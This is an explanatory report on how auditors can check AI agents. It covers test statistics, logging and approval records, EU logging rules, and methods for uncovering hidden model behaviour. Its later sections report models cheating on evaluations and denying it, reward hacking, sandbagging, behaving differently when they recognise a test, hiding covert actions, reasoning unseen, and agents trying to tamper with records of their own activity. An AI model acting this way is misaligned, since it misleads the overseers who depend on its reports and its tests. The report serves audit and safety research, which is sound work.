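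Related trials are perhaps the easiest problem to overlook. AI developers often write a few test templates and generate many variants of each, for instance by changing the supplier's name and the amount. If the agent misreads one invoice layout, it will probably misread most variants of that layout, so the hundredth variant adds little information.

Let *r* be the correlation between two runs of the same template. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if they always give the same result. If a single run has variance σ², the sum of *n* runs from one template has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ², where the second term comes from the correlated pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

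(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent runs, the variance would be just σ² ÷ *n*. The factor 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* is the design effect, and a group of *n* related runs is worth only this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 clean runs, made from 100 templates with 100 variants each, and *r* is 0.1. Each template then counts as 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9.17, independent runs, and the whole test counts as about 917. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.33%. A reader who treated all 10,000 runs as independent would calculate 0.03%.

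More variants would hardly help. With *r* at 0.1, a template can never be worth more than 10 independent runs, so 100 templates can't be worth more than 1,000, however many variants each has. Reaching the equivalent of 30,000 independent runs would take about 5,700 templates with 10 variants each, or 30,000 templates used once each.

The auditor can't estimate *r* from a test without failures, because every run has the same result. The estimate has to come from an earlier version or a similar agent that did fail sometimes. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to set *r* to 1 and count each template once, which makes the bound for the 10,000 runs 3%.

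### Estimating rare failures in AI models

Most cases in a random test are easy ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note, 3,000 random invoices will include about three. An auditor who instead tests 3,000 different credit notes and sees no wrong payment can put the failure rate on credit notes below 0.1%. Credit notes then add less than one in a million to the overall error rate, which would take 3 million random invoices to show. The auditor needs to know how common credit notes are, and has to repeat the test for every other risky kind of document.

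Importance sampling is the general form of this method. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for the difference. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on small language models by searching for inputs that lead to a chosen rare output. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both methods beat random sampling. The weighting is the hard part for an auditor, because nobody can describe exactly the inputs a working agent will receive.

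Another method is to estimate the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of questions grows. They used this pattern to forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts rely on real users asking the same kinds of question as the testers, which an attacker would not do.

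### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent's behaviour varies, so it may handle an invoice correctly once and get the same invoice wrong the next time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent run of a task, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure, the chance that all of several attempts succeed, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents.

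An average of 90% can also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Its operator could identify the failing tasks and put them outside the operating limits, which is impossible if the failures are random. An auditor can tell the two kinds of agent apart only by running the same tasks several times.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business, including ordering stock, over long periods. The best models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. An auditor therefore could not have learned much about a model's next run from watching one good run.

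*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. As well as accuracy, it measured whether agents behaved consistently across runs, coped with small changes to the task, failed predictably and avoided severe errors. Reliability had improved only slightly, despite large gains in capability. This is a good reason not to infer reliability from a high score on a capability test. Stronger models have come out since, so the result can't replace measuring the agent under audit.

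Running the same invoice repeatedly does little to lower the bound on the overall failure rate, because the results are closely related. An auditor with time for 33,000 runs could use 30,000 to test different invoices once each and the other 3,000 to test 300 invoices ten times each.

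## Which records make an audit possible?

Tests can estimate what an agent will probably do. To find out what it did last month, an auditor needs records, and companies often make claims that none of their records could confirm or refute. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, list what a company has to fix before anyone can check such a claim:

- the policy that the agent should follow, and which version of it;
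- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

They adapted the list from accounting. Before accepting an engagement, an accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported only if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records are complete. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

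### A firm that says a person approves every email

Zhao and colleagues invented their main example for teaching and did not run an agent for it. In the example, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and sends documents by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditor needs to know whether this is true, because if it is, the agent is decision support for email.

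The statement gives no policy, period, records or writers. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the exact attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

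This claim is narrower than the firm's because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent can also leak a secret in the text of an email, so an auditor who reports on the narrower claim should point out the difference.

Three records are relevant to the claim, each written by a different system. The agent writes its own log. The authorisation server logs the grants that people approved. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and the attachment's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

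The auditor may first see the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. This settles what the agent could do, but says nothing about what happened in March. The emails themselves lead to different findings:

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. Recipient and hash match in all three records. | Met the policy |
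| tx-23 | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window and names no grant. The gateway delivered the email to a press address. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant for it. | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry for it, and the server has no grant. Other people may have used the account. | Undecidable |

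Email tx-23 alone is enough to contradict the claim about March, but only if the server's log is complete, since a gap in the log could explain the missing grant. For tx-31, someone may have approved a grant that the firm then lost, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

A firm that had broken its policy would prefer a finding of "undecidable" to one of "contradicted", and could get it by losing the log that showed the violation. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. One solution is for the parties to agree beforehand on a worst-case count that treats missing records as violations, as the IDx-DR researchers did when they counted patients without a grade as errors.

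This also helps with claims that tolerate some errors, which the rule about a single violation does not cover. Suppose the gateway recorded 1,000 emails, of which 2 violated the policy and 10 are undecidable. The true share of violations is between 0.2% and 1.2%. The firm would meet a limit of 2% and exceed a limit of 0.1%, whatever the missing records contained. With a limit of 1%, the claim would be undecidable until the firm found some of those records.

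### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao and colleagues add three conditions for agents and prove that a claim cannot be supported without them. The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it can omit actions from their own log but cannot alter records kept by others.

The first condition is that an independent record, one that the agent and its team do not control, covers every action. Suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and email *c* without one, and leaves *c* out of its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only *a* and *b*. Anyone who reads only this log must give both agents the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong for the agent that sent *c*.

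Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's books and solve it by getting confirmations from banks and customers. A bank statement can confirm the log of the invoice agent described earlier. The auditor should check each payment in the log against the statement to find payments that never happened, and each payment on the statement against the log to find payments that the agent left out. A gateway, however, records only what passes through it, so if the email agent could also upload a file to a website, the mail gateway would have no trace of the upload.

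Approval also has to be tied to the exact content of the action. The confirmation for tx-23 shows only that the chat window recorded a click under somebody's account. Even a genuine approval is of little use if it covers only "send email", because the agent could change the recipient afterwards. For the invoice agent, an approval should include the amount and the account number. If it identifies only the invoice, an auditor can't tell from the records whether the clerk approved €4,800 or €48,000.

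Approving each action separately isn't necessary, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may encourage automation bias. Auditors can still check an approval for a batch if it lists every item. They also need a record of what happened before the approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that was properly approved. The record leaves out that the agent had first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and then changed the content and tried again. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check.

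The last condition is evidence that a log is complete, in addition to evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Companies often use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. If someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash, the company can't rewrite the whole chain without being detected. But a hash chain doesn't reveal actions that the agent never logged. In the example, every signature in the agent's log is valid, but the log has three entries while the gateway has four.

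Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 paper in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment shows that a valid hash chain doesn't prove a log is complete or accurate. It doesn't measure how often agents' logs are wrong, because the researchers made the errors themselves.

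The proofs are simple and mainly useful for showing a company which records to create before it makes a claim. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors reach better verdicts this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors give the right answer, including "undecidable" when that is correct.

An auditor should also ask how independent the second record is. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway, and an administrator might have access to all three logs. A bank statement is stronger evidence because the bank has no reason to hide the agent's mistakes.

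### What the records cannot show

Even a full set of records leaves some questions open. These examples adapt claims from Zhao and colleagues to the invoice agent:

| Claim | Records that could settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logs every payment | The agent's log, matched in both directions with the bank statements | Payments from an account that the auditor doesn't know about |
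| A clerk approves every payment above €5,000 | Approvals in the accounting system that name the amount and account, matched with the bank statements | What the clerk understood |
| The agent follows the purchasing policy | The policy in force at the time, applied to the payments and approvals | Rules that need judgement, such as "pay only for work of acceptable quality" |

The records can show that a clerk approved each payment, but the auditor needs the planted errors described earlier to find out whether the approvals were reliable.

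The records also don't establish who is legally responsible. If the clerk approved a payment to a fraudster, relying on the agent's misleading summary, the records may show each step but not who should bear the loss.

### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known duty to keep such records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the user monitor the system.

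Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or require a person or a separate system to write them.

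*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is in neither group, so its owner may never have to keep these logs.

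According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. Michigan's agency finished reviewing its fraud findings more than a year after the last automatic one. Logs kept for only six months would have been gone by then, so reviewers could not have used them to tell whether a person or the software had made a finding.

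A draft European logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, would require providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing approval could have its own log entry.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system functioned from the logs it generates. It defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, so a signed log lacks integrity if it is incomplete, and the agent's own log can't establish that it is complete.

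The draft European standard builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the Act. Neither seems to be finished. Zhao and colleagues found that in September 2026 the international standard was at its final-draft stage and the European one was still awaiting approval. The European Parliament research service's guide *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, mentions only one published standard for high-risk systems under the Act, which covers quality management. The EU postponed the duties partly because these standards were delayed.

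Standards for authorising agents are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working-group draft from September 2026 called AI Identity Management System. It comes closer to what the email example needs, because it does not accept a confirmation in an agent's own interface unless the authorisation server has issued a matching grant. But its minimum log entry includes the action requested without details such as the recipient, so a log could meet this minimum and still not show where tx-23 went. Zhao and colleagues want such standards to add those details and to name a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences.

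### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Rules for vehicles are more specific because they are based on the questions investigators ask after a crash. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of readings, such as altitude, speed and control positions, in a crash-protected box. The pilots don't write this record, but it does depend on the aircraft's own sensors.

A recorder doesn't help an audit if it overwrites the evidence first. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, investigators had no recording of the cockpit conversation because the voice recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time. Later that year, the US Congress required 25-hour voice recorders.

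A UN regulation requires cars that can drive themselves in a traffic lane to record when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. These entries can show whether the person or the software was driving at the moment of a crash, but they don't explain why the software braked late. The recorder also isn't fully independent, because the carmaker builds it.

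The agreement for an audit should also give the auditor access to the original records, because a company that controls them can leave important facts out of its own summary. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi's cameras recorded this, but Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the US road safety regulator, and later admitted that it had submitted a false report. An auditor who relied on the company's summary would have missed the most serious part of the accident.

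### What companies disclose about their agents

Outsiders usually can't tell which records exist. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at several universities, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the survey found no public information about third-party tests. Companies may run tests they don't publish, so the survey measures disclosure rather than safety. A customer who wants to know what a developer means by "human approval" will often have to ask.

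Using the product is a poor substitute for access to its records. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a chat companion they had built and tested with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita was supposed to build up a picture of each user and of its own development by merging new observations with old ones. The merging never happened in two of its three memory layers, because the software compared sentences by splitting them at spaces and Japanese does not put spaces between words.

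Users rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale, and that layer did work. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the memory behind it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. But only one of the nine believed that Lita was changing and growing through their conversations. Ikeda and Ishikawa themselves found the fault only about four months after the trial, when they compared the code with the logs. This is one small case, but it suggests why an auditor should check that a safeguard ran, even if the product seems to work and its developer believes it does.

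### Privacy, volume and cost

Keeping a second record of every action raises privacy concerns because it duplicates information about who wrote to whom, who received money, and which employee approved the payment and when. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can access them and for how long they are kept, but do not otherwise discuss privacy.

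Hashes let an auditor confirm, without opening the file, that the agent sent the approved one. They protect short pieces of data, such as bank account numbers, less well, because someone who obtains a plain hash can hash every plausible number until one matches. These fields need a secret key or tighter access. An auditor also needs approval times to judge whether the review was real, but a manager could use them to pressure slow employees, which would make the review worse.

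If a company keeps only the necessary fields, auditors can answer only the questions that the parties thought of in advance. After an unexpected failure, investigators will want to see what the agent read, which tools it tried and perhaps the reasoning it wrote down. A company could keep these detailed records for a few months and the short ones for years. The right periods depend on how long it usually takes to discover errors.

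A company can easily store records of every payment an AI agent makes. At 5,000 payments a day, keeping three one-kilobyte records per payment takes about 15 megabytes a day, or 5.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping 200 kilobytes of detail on each payment would take about 365 gigabytes a year, still a minor expense for a company making that many payments. Storing everything is much harder for a driverless car, whose cameras and other sensors produce far more data.

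Staff time is likely to be most of the cost. Records from different systems fail to match for innocent reasons, such as when the agent logs a payment before midnight and the bank logs it after. If 0.5% of the 5,000 daily payments fail to match and each takes ten minutes to explain, staff have to spend more than four hours a day on them. Better matching software can reduce this, and checking the grant before the payment leaves would prevent some mismatches. Examining only a sample of the remaining mismatches costs less, but then the company can claim only that violations are probably rare, because an unexamined mismatch could be a payment without approval.

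## How can an auditor find behaviour that ordinary tests do not show?

An engineer who audits a car's brakes knows what they are for, which inputs they can receive and what a fault looks like. An auditor of a general-purpose AI agent knows much less about the system. A language model that pays invoices can also write emails, search the web or run code if its permissions allow, and no set of test invoices covers everything it might do with those abilities.

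The agent may also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in all of its capability tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it afterwards. An invoice agent with a target for clearing its queue might similarly mark disputed invoices as settled.

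A system can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

### Four kinds of access

How far an auditor can look into such a system depends on what the developer and the operator allow. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

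- With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input), and lets the auditor train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built the system and how people use it, including training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

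Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which was mostly what outside auditors of the leading models had when they wrote, was not enough. A model can receive too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so the auditor mainly finds failures that somebody thought to look for. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. For example, one invoice agent may have a model that would obey instructions hidden in an invoice and a filter that removes them, while another has a model that ignores them. The two look the same from outside until someone changes the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

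*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Such access carries less risk than deeper access, the auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works inside, and the results are supposedly "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that last advantage, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in an audit than in practice.

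To address developers' worry that deeper access would leak their models, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their methods on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. A company that rents the model behind its invoice agent has only black-box access, so it can't grant an auditor more. It can provide the agent's instructions, permissions and logs, but information about the model's training or internal workings has to come from the model's developer.

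The main methods for finding unexpected behaviour need different kinds of access:

| Method | Access it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated deployment | Records of real use, and the ability to run the new version | Roughly how often faults will occur in ordinary use | Situations that the records don't contain |
| Adversarial testing | Outputs at least; weights for the strongest attacks | That a particular failure is possible | How often it will happen, and which other failures exist |
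| Conversations run by an auditing model | Outputs, and preferably written reasoning | Faults that develop over several exchanges | Behaviour that its instructions don't lead it towards |
| Examination of training data | Outside-the-box | What the model could have learned, and where a fault came from | Whether the model did learn it |
| Study of internal workings | White-box | Information that the model uses but doesn't state | Anything that researchers can't yet interpret |

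### Replaying real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the faults. Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, the share of replies with a given fault is a forecast of how often that fault will occur after release.

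The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

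The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, a fault in which the model makes superficial use of its search tool as if it were a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

To apply the method to the invoice agent, an auditor could replay last month's mailbox up to a given invoice, then let the new version choose the next step with a simulated bank in place of the real one. The simulated bank would have to reject transfers and lose confirmations about as often as the real one does. If it never failed, the replay would miss the duplicate payments that a lost confirmation can cause.

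An outside auditor without access to private records can use public ones, at least for chatbots. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast real-world misalignment. For three recent models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, than in the other categories. Public chats are therefore a poor substitute for the company's own records when auditing an agent.

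### Attacks, auditing models and training data

Replays contain mostly ordinary situations, so an auditor also needs people or programs that try to make the system fail. With black-box access, they guess which inputs might cause a failure. With white-box access, a program can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure. Casper and colleagues note that some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish, so people would rarely have tried them. The auditor can also train the model a little further. If a harmful ability soon returns, the developer had only suppressed it, which matters if customers are allowed to train the model themselves.

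When an agent works for hours, the auditor has to judge its whole sequence of actions, because each step may be permissible on its own. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. An auditor can ask for a test based on each past incident with the invoice agent, though these tests cover only the incidents that someone noticed.

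A language model can also run the tests. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, expands a short instruction into a long conversation with the model under test, such as one in which the model has an opportunity to deceive its user. Sheahan and Carroll compared a published Petri ranking of 11 models with their own ranking, based on ordinary WildChat conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, although Petri is designed to provoke rare and serious misbehaviour. One explanation they offer is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as made-up facts. An auditor interested in deception should therefore examine the conversations about deception instead of relying on the overall score. An auditing model may also share blind spots with the model it tests, which is a question of the auditor's independence.

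An auditor can search training data for the source of a known fault, or for signs of one that nobody has seen yet. Audits of widely used public datasets have uncovered hateful and illegal material that earlier checks had overlooked. But an auditor who searches only for examples of bad behaviour may miss other data that causes it. In an experiment in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a model acquired unwanted behaviour from 40,000 documents that only described it, written as reports on fictional tests.

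Studying a model's internal workings can occasionally provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get any other way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can at best try many conversations and find no sign of this. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is very unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. If a classifier can tell, that is only weak evidence that the model is adapting, because the activations may contain a lot of information about users that never affects the answers.

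### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test these methods by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a reward-hacking objective in a model, which made it aim for high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained the model to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it.

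This shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. By Wilson's method, three successes in four are compatible with any success rate from about 30% to 95%, and all four teams examined the same model. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Participants know there is something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary product has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

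AISI used a later game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This supports the argument for deeper access.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

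The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
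| Replies from a version of the model steered internally towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool did not need access to the model's internals, which is some evidence against the claim that white-box access is the most valuable kind. White-box access still helped in particular cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that translates activations into recognisable concepts raised that to 8, although the best black-box tools raised it to 15.

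The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

More evidence did not always help the investigator. One model wrote code that passed the given tests without solving the problem. A tool correctly pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used questions to pursue ideas from Petri. An auditor should therefore check both whether the investigator had a tool and how it used it.

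Repeating an audit may also help less than the averages suggest. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, 12 runs would give a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. But the investigator reliably found some behaviours that are visible in ordinary replies, such as flattery, and hardly ever found some of the others without the right tool. So if the first few runs miss a behaviour, the same method will probably keep missing it.

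Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that planted faults are good stand-ins for natural ones. Planting a fault through narrow training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse and harder to find. The original model also had quirks of its own, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it. Nobody knows which way of planting a fault best imitates a natural one, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying audit tools on many kinds of model.

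Another problem is that the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model had something to find. In the terms used earlier for human reviewers, it measures *c* but not *f*. A real auditor who made ten accusations against a product, at most one of them true, would be of little use. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, and a better investigator might do more with the same tools. It would be sensible for an auditor who finds nothing to state how often the same method has found planted behaviour, and in which kinds of model.

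### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is now common in the strongest models. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing this down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of test awareness in 6.5%. An auditor who reads only what a model writes will therefore underestimate how often it detects a test.

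A model's awareness of being tested is a problem for an audit if it changes what the model does. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed passages about being in a test from the reasoning of the model o3, its rate of covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it hid, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but OpenAI also accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

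More recent evidence points the other way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

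These findings are compatible because they concern different behaviour. A model that detects signs of an honesty test may hide less, while one that misclassifies a safety test as a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would normally follow. An auditor therefore can't simply adjust a test result downwards to allow for the model's awareness of being tested, because the bias may go in either direction, depending on what the model infers the auditor wants.

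Awareness of testing also makes a clean result weaker evidence. If an auditor sees no violations in 1,000 runs, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 0.3%. But suppose the model wrote in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test. Only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it is unaware of a possible test, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of about 7%. Even in some of those 40, the model may have been aware without writing it down.

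How often a model suspects a test is best judged against live use, where it may suspect one too. Replaying real conversations does well by this measure. Williams and colleagues found that models recognised a test in these replays about as often as they suspected one in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. For the invoice agent, the auditor can go further by planting false invoices in the real mailbox and holding the resulting payments. The agent then has few clues to the test beyond the invoice itself, although an artificial-looking invoice may give the test away, as it can with human reviewers.

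If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested during its own tests, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. This seems reasonable, because otherwise the developer and the auditor would be testing the model in two different states, and nobody could tell whether a disagreement between their results came from the testers or from the model.

### Written reasoning as evidence

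Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading this reasoning. Reading it can also expose a false report. AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning. If the invoice agent tells a clerk that a delivery is confirmed, but wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't find the confirmation, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

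Reading a model's reasoning helps an auditor find some faults more than others. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grading model, the average forecast error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where a model's output overstates its confidence, the error became about three times as large. An auditor can check from outputs alone whether a payment went to the right account, but it is much harder to establish from them whether a wrong payment was deliberate.

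Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than finding something, and it is getting weaker. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model's explanation of a decision doesn't always match how it reached it. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

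OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. It also reported that some agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The agents' reasoning about these attempts remained readable, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning.

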